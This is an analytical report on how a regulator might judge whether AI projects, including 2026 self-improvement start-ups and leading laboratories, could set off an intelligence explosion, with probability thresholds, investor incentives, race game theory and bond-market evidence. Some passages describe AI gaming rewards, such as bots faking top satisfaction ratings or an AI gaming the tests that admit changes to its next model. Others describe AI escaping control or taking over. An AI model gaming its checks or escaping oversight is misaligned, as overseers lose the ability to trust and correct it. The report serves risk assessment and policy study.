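A project with one flag has a 7.5 per cent probability of being a Birch, which merits notice and inspection but not a halt. Two independent flags raise the probability to 39 per cent, still just short of what a halt requires. An assessor can therefore act on a project without first deciding whether it is a Birch.

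In this example, all 200 companies should give notice whatever their test results, because even a project that passes the test has a 0.22 per cent chance of having Singularity potential, which is above 0.1 per cent. The regulator can use the test to decide where to send the inspectors.

The rule needs two corrections because some measures avoid less loss than it assumes. A notice stops nothing by itself. If it leads to a successful intervention only one time in twenty, it avoids 50 units on average instead of 1,000, and it is justified only if the probability is above 2 per cent. A halt also avoids less if a rival would reach the same point a few months later.

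The rule also compares each measure only with doing nothing. Suppose inspection would avoid 600 of the 1,000 units because the inspectors could insist on precautions. For a project at 50 per cent, inspection gains 0.5 × 600 − 30, or 270 units, while a halt gains 0.5 × 1,000 − 400, or 100. A halt is therefore better than doing nothing, but it is better than inspection only above 92.5 per cent.

### When enormous stakes meet tiny probabilities

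Someone who fears human extinction will object that a loss of 1,000 units is far too small. If the loss is a trillion units, a halt is justified when the probability is above 4 in 10 billion, and the regulator would have to shut down even spam filters. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. However implausible the threat, the stranger can name so many victims that paying seems right.

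The calculation goes wrong because it includes the tiny chance that continuing a project leads to catastrophe but leaves out the tiny chance that stopping it does. Stopping could delay a drug that would have ended a pandemic, for example, or send a careful team's researchers to a careless rival. At odds of one in a billion, nobody can tell whether continuing or stopping is more dangerous, and the chance that the assessor has misunderstood the whole problem is far greater than the chance of either catastrophe.

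Enormous stakes also make little difference to which projects a regulator should look at first. A regulator with limited staff should start with the projects where each hour of staff time most reduces the probability of disaster. Multiplying the loss by a billion raises the importance of every project by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

This objection does not justify a company in ignoring a 5 per cent chance that its project has Singularity potential. People routinely insure their houses against fires that are much less likely than that. The objection applies to projects for which nobody can describe a plausible path to an intelligence explosion.

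### When to wait for better evidence

Waiting can be better than taking an expensive measure immediately, even when the probability is high enough to justify it. At 50 per cent, an immediate halt gains 100 units over doing nothing. Suppose an inspection will reveal within six months whether the project has Singularity potential. A regulator that waits for the result, and halts the project only if it has that potential, gains 0.5 × (1,000 − 400), or 300 units, minus the cost of the inspection.

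The danger is that the project passes the point of no return during the wait. In this example, ignoring the small cost of the inspection, waiting is still better unless the chance of that is more than two thirds. At 90 per cent, however, an immediate halt gains 500 units and waiting gains at most 540, so waiting is worse if that chance is more than about 7 per cent. Real inspections never give certain answers, which makes waiting less valuable in both cases.

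Delaying a decision makes sense only if useful evidence will arrive in the meantime. A regulator that waits six months without arranging a measurement will know little more at the end. The deadline should also depend on the project's generation time, because a three-month loop will have run twice in those six months.

### A protein-structure model

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It has saved biologists a great deal of laboratory work, and two of its creators shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But knowing the shape of a protein doesn't help anyone train the next AI model, so AlphaFold lacks the top signal on the checklist for early judgement.

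This is about as clear as such cases get. The probability is still not zero, since a method that AlphaFold's engineers invented for proteins might also help with language models. AlphaFold's developer also runs one of the leading AI laboratories, which is a reason to assess the laboratory separately.

### The start-ups founded for self-improvement

The start-ups that raised money in 2026 to build self-improving AI are much harder to judge. Huxiu's *半年砸进200亿元，顶级资本正在疯狂下注* (2026) counted more than $5 billion of investment in the field since January. The companies typically had twenty or thirty staff and no product when they raised their first large sums. According to Huxiu, investors worry that bigger training runs are bringing smaller gains, and see self-improvement as the most radical candidate for the next source of growth. So they are investing in the possibility of a working self-improvement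 loop, and their money isn't evidence that one exists.

**Recursive** emerged in May 2026 with $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. By July it had about 25 employees and had committed $410 million, nearly two thirds of the money, to a single Amazon contract for computing power. Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, reported that the company calls this the smallest such deal it will sign. Richard Socher, its chief executive, explained that "it's less about headcount and more about agent count".

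The company makes very large claims. Socher said in Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* (2026) that recursive self-improvement was the clearest path to superintelligence. In a conference talk the same month, *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), Socher described a "Eureka machine" that would eventually make nearly all of humanity's inventions. GV, one of the company's lead investors, describes in *Recursive Superintelligence* a nearer goal of building a system with the capability of "50,000 PhDs" that would work on AI research first.

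*First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026), Recursive's first published results, describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. The system set records in three contests: training a language model on a fixed budget, training a small one as fast as possible, and speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. In one case it beat a record that people had been improving for two years.

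AI agents do best on tasks with quick, automatic scores, as these contests have, and companies with no special design for self-improvement can also make some progress on them. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives results for 18 general-purpose models on a version of the small-model contest. The best, Claude Fable 5, closed 82 per cent of the gap to the human record in about nine days of autonomous work. Recursive did better, but its result has a low likelihood ratio because many harmless projects come close to matching it.

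A later result is stronger evidence. Recursive's *Introducing Flint* presents a coding model, free to download and small enough for a laptop, that a small team of people and agents built in under four months. It leads models of its size and type on several coding tests, though Recursive warns that it may need more guidance than the larger commercial models. The company's automated system worked on nearly every stage. For example, when compressing the finished model, it also compressed the final layer, which engineers usually leave alone. It then added a training stage to recover the lost accuracy, which took about half as many steps as Recursive's comparison method.

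The improvements had to work together in a finished model, so at least some of them survived integration. In Burtsev's terms, the operational closure was above zero. But Flint is the result of only one cycle, and the model itself is the kind of product that an Alder would sell. Recursive's goal is a research process that improves with each model it produces, and the company calls Flint its starting point. An assessor has to see whether Flint helps the system find more improvements for the next model, with the same staff and chips.

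Socher has said more about control than the other founders have in their funding announcements. He spoke about it at a conference on 7 December, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*, reported his arguments:

- **Supplies.** Even a factory full of robots that build robots would need materials and computing power from a supply chain.
- **Rewards.** People at Recursive define the rewards and the environments in which the AI improves itself, so "we believe we have enough control over the technology".
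- **Customers.** A company that spends billions on an AI that doesn't do what people want will switch it off.

The argument about supplies works well against an explosion that needs new factories, but it is much weaker against a software explosion, which could run on chips the company already rents.

Socher's own example weakens his argument about rewards. Someone tells an AI to raise a company's customer satisfaction score, and the quickest way is to build a million bots that phone the service line and give top marks. When the instructions require real customers, the AI offers every caller a $1,000 gift certificate in return for a top rating. People defined the reward both times and didn't get what they wanted. The company would soon notice the cost of the gift certificates, but in automated research an AI might similarly learn to game the tests that decide which changes go into the next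 model, and that could be much harder to notice.

Lichtenberg pointed out that the argument about customers depends on people discovering the problem while they can still switch the AI off. The argument also doesn't cover systems that a company uses only for its own research, which have no customers. Socher did accept that an AI trained to hack will get better at hacking, and called that a major issue. He considers self-improvement a matter of degree. That fits Burtsev's model, in which a loop can amplify slowly at first, but it doesn't guarantee that the loop will stay slow.

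**Discovery Loop** has the best-known founders. Jeff Dean, formerly Google DeepMind's chief scientist, started it in August with three other senior Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. By 2 December the company had 43 people and $1.2 billion. Huxiu reported in October that it was already looking for more money at a $50 billion valuation.

Dean wrote that the company had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents work on its models and infrastructure, and that it was "starting to close the loop". He also said its staff were "at least 10x as productive per person" as any he had seen elsewhere, based on "various metrics" that he didn't name. The number of loops measures activity, as does the running time of OpenAI's agents. If the company later dropped nearly all the changes the loops produced, they would have contributed almost nothing to its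 next model. The tenfold figure would be extraordinary if it referred to research that reaches the next model, but a company that has just built its own coding tools could also get it by counting code or experiments.

Dean wrote that the company's custom infrastructure gives it "complete control" over how agents and staff write code changes and over when and where experiments run. This is valuable because a company that knows where every experiment is running can stop it. But controlling how research is run doesn't ensure that staff would recognise a harmful change among thousands of automated ones. An inspector could test whether they would by planting a few harmful changes.

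Mirendil had no product in June, when it announced that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Its founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, had worked at Google and then spent about a year at Anthropic. Dina (2026) wrote in *Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* that the company planned to sell the kind of system that large laboratories keep for themselves, one that designs experiments, evaluates models and runs the next round of training. A university biology group could use it to build a model for finding drug targets without hiring machine-learning specialists. Huxiu reported that within about three months, Mirendil was discussing a valuation of $5 billion.

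Neyshabur's pitch is more about access to self-improving AI than control of it. If the product works, most of its customers will be companies like Alder or smaller. A customer that develops AI could use the product to complete a self-improvement loop, and Mirendil's internal value of R would not reveal this. The degree of control would then depend on whom Mirendil sells to and whether it can see how they use the product. An assessor should ask Neyshabur about both.

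**Ineffable Intelligence**, in London, differs from the others. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on programs that teach themselves to play games, raised $1.1 billion for it in April at a valuation of $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, called this Europe's largest seed investment ever. The British government invested through Sovereign AI, whose head of ventures described the goal as a system that discovers new knowledge "from its own experience, rather than ours". Huang and Lin, writing for another investor in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the system as a "superlearner" that acquires everything from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs without any pretraining.

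The founders have a real record, since three of the six "cofounders" who joined by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which could beat the best human players at the strategy game StarCraft II. But a program that masters a game does little for the next generation of AI, and a superlearner would contribute to a self-improvement loop only if it learned to do AI research. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technological paradigms, better coordination between agents, and recursive self-improvement. Ineffable is closer to a new paradigm than to recursive self-improvement, so an assessor who looks only for a loop may underestimate it.

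Silver's method gives developers the same means of control that Socher relies on, because whoever trains a reinforcement learning model sets its reward. The call-centre tale applies here too. A system that has learned nothing from human writing might also pursue its reward in ways that are harder to foresee. Ineffable confirmed the new hires to Kahn but declined to comment further, so a regulator would have to raise these points with the company directly.

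The pattern extends beyond these four. Ricursive Intelligence, spelled with an i, wants AI to design better chips for AI. Its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* announced another coding model that anyone can download, a variant of the one behind its chip-design platform. In China, one start-up founded in June raised nearly 400 million yuan within three months, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September that recursive self-improvement was the path to superintelligence. So far, the visible results of all these projects are useful sub-Singularity systems, but early results from a Birch might look the same.

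| Start-up | Best evidence so far | How an Alder could also produce it | What to ask for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | A finished model, with AI's help at nearly every stage | Good tools can improve one model without improving the tools | Whether Flint speeds up work on its successor |
| Discovery Loop | Over 5,000 improvement loops in about three months | Most loops may find nothing that lasts | How many changes are still in use at full scale |
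| Mirendil | Founders from Google and Anthropic | Many ordinary start-ups have such founders | Customers' results compared with the next-best tools |
| Ineffable | Staff who built record-breaking game programs | Mastering games has not fed back into AI research | A result in AI research itself |

### A leading laboratory's automated research

The evidence is stronger for OpenAI and Anthropic than for any start-up, because their systems have already helped build several generations of models. Both companies also have far more computing power, and METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had probably doubled. These signals are partly correlated, since money buys both chips and faster progress, but METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the speedup.

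Some evidence points the other way. Rough calculations put R at about 0.6, and Epoch AI's early answer to whether AI can automate AI research was no. An assessor should give both full weight in the likelihood ratio. They lower it, but the remaining evidence is still much stronger than for any of the start-ups.

### What survives a tenfold change in the starting probability

The next step is to put numbers on the three kinds of project. These percentages are again invented. They describe how many projects of each sort would look like the example in question:

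| Looks like | With Singularity potential | Without | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protein-structure model | 0.4% | 80% | 0.005 |
| A self-improvement start-up | 35% | 7% | 5 |
| A leading laboratory's research programme | 60% | 1.5% | 40 |

On the list of 200 projects, this would mean about 158 specialised tools like AlphaFold, 15 start-ups and 4 leading laboratories, with the rest in between. The start-ups share one ratio because there is too little evidence to justify separate ones.

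An assessor can now see what happens if the starting probability is ten times lower or higher than 1 per cent:

| Project | Starting at 0.1% | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | 0.0005%: nothing | 0.005%: nothing | 0.06%: nothing |
| Self-improvement start-up | 0.5%: notice | 4.8%: notice, inspection | 36%: notice, inspection |
| Leading laboratory | 3.8%: notice, inspection | 29%: notice, inspection | 82%: notice, inspection, and a halt is worth its cost |

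In every column, the regulator can leave the protein model alone, should hear from the start-ups but not halt them on present evidence, and should inspect the leading laboratories. Two other decisions depend on the starting probability. Inspecting the start-ups is not worthwhile at the lowest probability, and halting a laboratory is worth considering only at the highest. Even then, inspection would be the better choice if it could avoid 600 of the 1,000 units.

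Two people who agree about all the evidence from 2026 can therefore still disagree about a halt, because one bases their starting probability on past technologies and the other on human evolution. They have much less reason to disagree about notice.

The same table also shows the effect of errors in the other numbers, because while the probabilities are small, overestimating the loss or a likelihood ratio tenfold has about the same effect as overestimating the starting probability tenfold. If two of these estimates are ten times too high, the start-ups no longer merit notice, and the laboratories still merit notice but not inspection.

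New evidence could also move a start-up to a different row. Recursive might show, for example, that Flint had made its research system better at improving the next model. If that signal had a likelihood ratio of 8, the company's total would be 5 × 8 = 40, the same as a leading laboratory's. It would then merit inspection whichever of the three starting points was used.

A sceptic can use the table in reverse, working back from a decision to the starting probability it requires. With a likelihood ratio of 40, a leading laboratory merits notice unless the starting probability is below about 1 in 40,000. Someone who thinks it doesn't merit notice has to defend a lower starting probability or explain why the evidence from the laboratories is weaker than it looks.

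## How uncertainty about the outcome changes what investors and developers do

A regulator who thinks a leading laboratory has a 29 per cent chance of having Singularity potential will want to inspect it, but an investor deciding whether to buy its shares may have good reason to ignore that chance. In his chapter, Miller works out what follows when investors think this way, and he found many of his own predictions horrific.

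### Why a shareholder can ignore foom

Miller's argument has three premises:

1. A small investor can't affect the outcome. If one person declines to buy the shares, somebody else buys them at the same price, and the company does the same research.
2. Foom makes all investments equal. Shares and government bonds both become worthless, and how people fare afterwards doesn't depend on what they owned before.
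3. Investors care only about how their decisions affect themselves.

Investors should therefore value a company only by the outcomes in which money survives. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Miller compared this to betting that a huge asteroid will miss the Earth. A bettor can safely stake everything, because if the asteroid hits, nobody will be left to collect.

The investor therefore needs only one number, which is the chance of riches divided by the chance that money survives:

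| | Riches | Unsuccessful | Foom | Riches, if money survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller's Path 7 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Miller's Path 8 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 50% |
| Failure means bankruptcy | 10% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Failure usually means foom | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% |

A company on Path 8 might write thousands of self-improving programs in the hope that one of them makes money, and it would almost certainly cause a Singularity. But on both paths, the chance of riches if there is no Singularity is one half. If the dividends are the same, an investor choosing between the company's shares and a government bond should therefore find the shares as attractive on Path 8 as on Path 7.

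The last two rows, which use invented numbers, illustrate a worse result. Both companies have a 10 per cent chance of riches, but the second would find it much easier to raise money, because most of its failures would also wipe out the bond. Compared with holding the bond, the shareholder does better with riches, worse if the company is unsuccessful, and the same with foom.

Small investors also have no reason to care what kind of foom they might get. If two research paths offer the same odds of riches, but one could end in paradise and the other, slightly cheaper, could end in extinction, investors should prefer the cheaper one.

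Muehlhauser objected that investors who fear foom can refuse to fund it. Miller answered with an analogy to a mine that contains a precious metal and perhaps a monster that would destroy civilisation if woken. He argued that an investor who refuses to fund the mine is no safer, because someone who doesn't believe in the monster will fund it instead, so the investor might as well share the profits.

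Even a tiny influence is arguably worth using if billions of years of happiness are at stake. Miller pointed out that people who believe in a Singularity rarely act on this argument. Most of them, himself included, spend money on holidays and sweets that they could have given to an organisation working to improve the odds.

### A reason to avoid a safety framework

In another of Miller's examples, a company has a 2 per cent chance of building AGI. If it succeeds, it can decide whether to let the AGI set off an intelligence explosion (foom). Investors get nothing from foom, so the company has to promise them that it will always choose riches.

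Suppose programmers already have a reliable framework for building friendly AI, so that any intelligence explosion, or "foom", would create a utopia. If a company used the framework and promised to avoid a foom, nobody would believe it, because everyone there, and even its investors, would rather live in the utopia than collect dividends. The promise is easy to believe if a foom would kill everyone. The company therefore has a reason to make its AI incompatible with the framework so that it can raise money. This makes an accidental foom more likely to be fatal.

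Laboratories' public behaviour doesn't fit this prediction. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic presented its stock-market listing as a step towards reducing AI's dangers. Miller allowed one exception, that a company might adopt the framework if doing so made commercial failure less likely. This exception may be the normal case, since customers don't want a model that ignores their instructions. The example also depends on investors taking a utopian foom seriously enough to worry that the company will choose it.

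Investors who profit only if a project yields useful systems plausibly have no reason to pay for precautions that matter only if it sets off a Singularity. They would pay to stop a chatbot from insulting customers, but not for a way to halt an intelligence explosion.

### The conjurer and his rivals

Developers with rivals can also ignore part of the risk, even without outside investors. Miller explains this with a story about a man who finds a magic book for summoning genies. The man has to choose how powerful his genie will be without knowing the right level. A genie that is too weak will be useless, one that is too strong will escape his control and destroy mankind, and one somewhere in between will obey him and bring him gold. Just before he finishes the spell, he learns that other people have the same book and are about to summon genies too. Miller argues that he should now choose a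 more powerful genie.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose it is equally likely that genies are strong or weak by nature. A mild spell brings gold if they are strong and does nothing if they are weak. A powerful spell destroys the world if they are strong and brings gold if they are weak. Gold is worth 1, and the end of the world is worth −9. A conjurer with no rivals gets 0.5 on average from the mild spell and −4 from the powerful one, so he chooses the mild one.

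Now suppose he has so many rivals that, if genies are strong, there is a 95 per cent chance that one of them will destroy the world. His own choice makes no difference in those cases, so he should ignore them. The mild spell brings gold only if genies are strong and his rivals have all been lucky, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. The powerful spell is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 × 9, or 0.275, so he switches to it. His rivals reason the same way, which makes it even more likely that one of them will destroy the world if genies are strong. This gives each of them a further reason to choose more power.

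In the report's terms, a genie that is strong by nature is like a Birch, and one that is weak by nature is like an Alder. A developer with rivals has a reason to plan as if its project were an Alder, because if such projects are Birches, a rival will probably set off the explosion anyway. Companies that can't tell which kind they have will therefore tend to assume it is the kind that needs less caution.

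This works only if the rivals' results are partly independent. If either all the projects explode or none does, a rival's explosion can ruin a developer only when the developer's own project explodes too, so having rivals changes nothing.

Competition for profit makes the effect of this uncertainty ambiguous. What an AI produces loses value as more developers can produce it, and if the world survives, that output is most plentiful when AI is inherently powerful. A developer should therefore give that possibility even less weight and choose a more powerful design. But a smaller prize also justifies less risk to the world, which favors a less powerful design. Miller could not say which effect is larger in general. In a military rivalry, a country should clearly choose more power if it would suffer badly when only its enemy had an obedient AI.

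*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models two causes of racing: the contest to be first, and the fact that each developer counts only its own share of a danger that threatens everyone. The model suggests that the contest matters more. The probability of catastrophe in the model is 12 per cent when only the contest is removed, and 33 per cent when developers count the whole danger but still compete to be first. The contest accounts for about 91 per cent of the risk that racing adds compared with coordination. This share depends on how intense a race the model assumes at the start, so it is not a measurement of the real industry.

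### Whether to start when a rival might

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reduced the race to a single choice. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and nothing to the other. It also causes an expected loss of r to both. Your payoff depends on whether a second start adds to the danger:

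| | Dangers add up | Dangers overlap completely |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Only you start | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Only your rival starts | −r | −r |
| Nobody starts | 0 | 0 |

If the dangers add up, starting always gains you 1 and costs you r, whatever your rival does. There are then three cases:

- **r below 0.5.** Both players start, and both are better off than if nobody had.
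- **r between 0.5 and 1.** Both players start, although both would prefer that neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- **r above 1.** Neither player starts, because starting hurts the player who does it.

The dangers would overlap completely if self-improvement either always ended in disaster or never did, no matter who started it. Suppose r is 1.5. If your rival holds back, you do better to hold back too, because starting would give you −0.5 instead of 0. If your rival starts, you do better to start too, because holding back would give you −1.5 instead of −0.5. The players can therefore end up both holding back or both starting.

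Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be so flammable that one candle would burn it down. Neither would light one if he lived there alone, but if one neighbour lights candles every evening, the other gains no safety by going without. Conitzer thinks people could get into this situation gradually. The neighbours have always used tiny candles, and when the shops suddenly sell only large ones, each still expects the other to light them. AI companies may likewise expect each other to pursue AI self-improvement because they have always pressed ahead with everything else. He believes they should be able to coordinate on the safer choice.

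The two versions differ most when the players disagree about the danger. Suppose you put r at 1.5 and your rival, who is sure to start, puts it at 0.25. Holding back is still your better choice if the dangers add up. If they overlap completely, it is better to start too, so the more optimistic player in effect decides for both. A company that says "they will do it anyway" is therefore assuming that the dangers overlap. Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two versions.

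Conitzer also doubts that anyone understands the risks well enough to estimate r. At an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI in October 2026, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement should go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks they varied so much because the participants had different outcomes in mind.

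Players may do better if they can change speed as they go than if they must choose once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually decide how fast to advance while safety research improves at a fixed rate. The firms always race when the risk of disaster is low, always hold back when it is high, and might do either in between. Holding back is harder to sustain if firms can hide their new systems for a while before releasing them, as AI laboratories do.

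Whether developers stop also depends on how much they trust each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg, 2026), each of two firms is unsure whether the other would follow if it halted. If trust is low enough, they race until disaster is certain. Greater openness can make things worse at first, according to Clark's summary of the paper in *Import AI 468*, because a firm that can quickly see whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

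### Owners who would weigh the lost scenarios

Hanson accepted Miller's logic but not his assumptions. He objected to the idea of one firm that builds everything, because he expects many firms to contribute small parts. He also argued that an ambitious, risky AI project is more likely to take place in a private company than in a publicly traded one. According to figures he cites, a controlling shareholder manages 83.2 per cent of private companies in the United States. Such an owner can affect the outcome, so Miller's first premise doesn't apply. She would consider scenarios in which money is worthless, including those in which she is dead.

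Anthropic now has both kinds of owner. It began trading on 19 November 2026 and sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). But Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), found that the founders kept a special class of share that will let them largely run the company.

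Founder control may not be enough to prevent a race, because the conjurer has no shareholders either. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company mainly plans to close the loop of self-improvement, expects to lose to its rivals if it fails, and does not intend to slow down unless the whole industry does. An owner who took foom seriously but expected a rival to cause it anyway would make the same plan.

The first premise also fails for the largest spenders. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that five companies pay for most AI infrastructure. Their capital spending was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. If one of the five stopped investing, small investors could not easily replace its spending.

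Miller's second premise, that wealth held before foom makes no difference after it, is true by definition. A real intelligence explosion may not have this effect. In the model of *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people who are richer when transformative AI arrives get more of the AI labour afterwards. People who expect this have a reason to save as much as they can beforehand, whereas Miller's investors don't care what they own when foom arrives.

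Investors might also buy AI shares to insure themselves against a singularity that would make them poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models one that raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical investor's by a quarter, because most of the gains go to the owners of private AI companies. Publicly traded AI shares pay well in that case, so in the model a 1 per cent chance of it in each period makes them cost roughly twice as much, relative to their dividends, as other shares. A risk of extinction narrows the gap, because no share would pay out after extinction. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen says one of its results is wrong as stated, though not the ones described here. If Chen is right about the insurance motive, a high share price could mean that investors expect AI to enrich the company but leave them worse off.

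### What bond prices can and cannot reveal

Miller compared the company's shares only with a bond, but investors can also spend their money now. On Path 8, a bond would be worth having only 2 per cent of the time. If everyone knew this, most people would rather spend. A bond would have to promise about fifty times as much to be equally attractive, and the shares would have to promise more too. Path 8 therefore makes it more expensive for every borrower in the world, including the company, to raise money. The two paths are equally attractive only if the bond pays the same on both.

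Researchers can use market prices to look for signs that investors expect foom. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that people who expect extinction or explosive growth have less reason to save, because they either won't be alive to spend the money or will be rich anyway. Either belief should push up long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation). If investors saw a 50 per cent chance that money would lose its value within ten years, they would want about 7 percentage points more interest a year. But real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so either investors thought transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) sets out the three economists' theory formally.

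Interest rates have risen since 2020, but apparently not because of AI. Many estimates of the natural rate, the real interest rate that the economy settles at once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one percentage point. If news about AI were responsible, the rise should have happened around the release of important models. But Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, found that the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in three-day periods around those releases.

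Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, had already found a similar pattern in US government bonds around 30 model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated in the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. With so few releases, some of the results over the longer period are no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

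Taken literally, the basic theory would mean that a typical release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for good news about AI to do either. Another explanation is that AI may enrich people who save most of what they earn, which raises demand for bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, question whether the falling yields are bad news about growth at all. In related work that Andrews and Farboodi discuss, AI improves the government's finances and so makes its debt safer. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extended the study to models that anyone can download and found that yields rose around their releases. A full explanation would have to cover that rise too.

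Andrews and Farboodi used Miller's logic for one of their tests. If two bonds pay out on the same date, the chance that money will be worthless by then lowers both prices by the same proportion. The ratio of the prices therefore depends only on what investors expect if money still has value. They compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones and found that the ratio changed around model releases, at least for longer maturities. So a change in the perceived chance of foom can't fully explain why yields fell.

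These methods have weaknesses as ways to sort projects. Relative prices, such as the price of one company's shares compared with a bond, leave out foom for the reason Miller gave. The general level of interest rates reflects foom but doesn't show which company is responsible, and a hundred successful Alders could raise rates as much as one Birch. Investors who expect foom may also do little to correct prices, since they can profit only if others come to agree with them while money still has value.

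### Sounding transformative and sounding ordinary

Because nobody can reliably tell an Alder from a Birch, a company has some freedom to describe itself as either. Investors pay more for a company that might transform the economy, while regulators leave an ordinary software company alone. The same project may therefore gain by sounding transformative to investors and ordinary to regulators. If Miller is right, it also loses nothing by telling investors about the risk of extinction, because they ignore those scenarios.

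In its filing of 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. According to Ortutay, the company also tells investors that models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale". The section on risks takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, while the equivalent section in rival SpaceX's filing has 38. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta.

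Anthropic therefore disclosed the danger to investors in a filing that regulators can also read. But Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems of control as routine, so that Anthropic can claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. Anthropic also played down the wider effects in its essay on self-improving AI, which says, in a passage Conitzer quotes, that achieving recursive improvement alone "does not suggest an immediate change" in how industry, society or markets work.

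The warnings did not deter buyers, as the shares cost $83 in the offering and closed at $97.17 on the first day. Miller would predict this, but it would also happen if investors regarded the warnings as legal boilerplate or thought extinction very unlikely.

The warnings are also weak evidence about the project. Securities law punishes companies for leaving out risks but rarely for listing too many, so lawyers for a project like Alder would also include extinction. The statement that Anthropic needs to close the loop to keep up with its rivals is more useful, because it describes what the company plans to do with investors' money. An assessor can compare that plan with what the company tells regulators about its automated research, and ask the company to explain any difference.

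Nobody has to write a similar document for people who don't own shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to everyone else. Miller's argument supports the idea, because the public bears the losses from foom that shareholders can ignore.

### Promises that depend on a declared outcome

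Some developers have made promises about what will happen if they succeed. These promises have to state a condition, and someone has to decide when a project has met it.

When OpenAI set up a profit-making company in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the non-profit that controlled the company. Nobody had to declare that AGI had arrived for the cap to apply, because the accounts would show when profits reached the limit. OpenAI also warned investors that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", which is a milder form of Miller's second premise. The cap reduced the financial prize, which should make a developer somewhat less willing to take risks if the contest for prizes drives the race. It did not make foom less attractive to shareholders. OpenAI dropped the cap in its restructuring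 of October 2025, and investors now hold ordinary shares with no limit on their gains.

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. A typical condition would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI itself judges the rival's values, caution and chances, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that the rival falls short on at least one of them. It has never announced that a rival met the condition.

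**The AGI clause.** OpenAI's original contract with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use and let OpenAI's board decide when the company had achieved it. OpenAI therefore stood to gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft by disputing it. In December 2024, the press reported that the companies had also agreed to define AGI as a system able to earn about $100 billion in profits. A successful Alder could meet that condition without amplifying, while a Birch might make money worthless before earning a tenth of that amount. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even after AGI. In April 2026 they also fixed OpenAI's payments to Microsoft until 2030, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. A declaration of AGI now has little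 effect on what either company receives.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", in which AI companies promise to give away a rising share of their profits if those profits ever pass a very high threshold, such as 1 per cent of the world's output (over $1 trillion a year). Auditors could check whether profits had passed the threshold, so a company would have little room to argue about what counts as AGI. The clause remains a proposal.

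| Arrangement | Who decides that the condition is met | Could an Alder meet it? | Does it help in foom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit cap | Accountants | Yes | No |
| Stop and assist | OpenAI | Yes | Perhaps, if it acts early enough |
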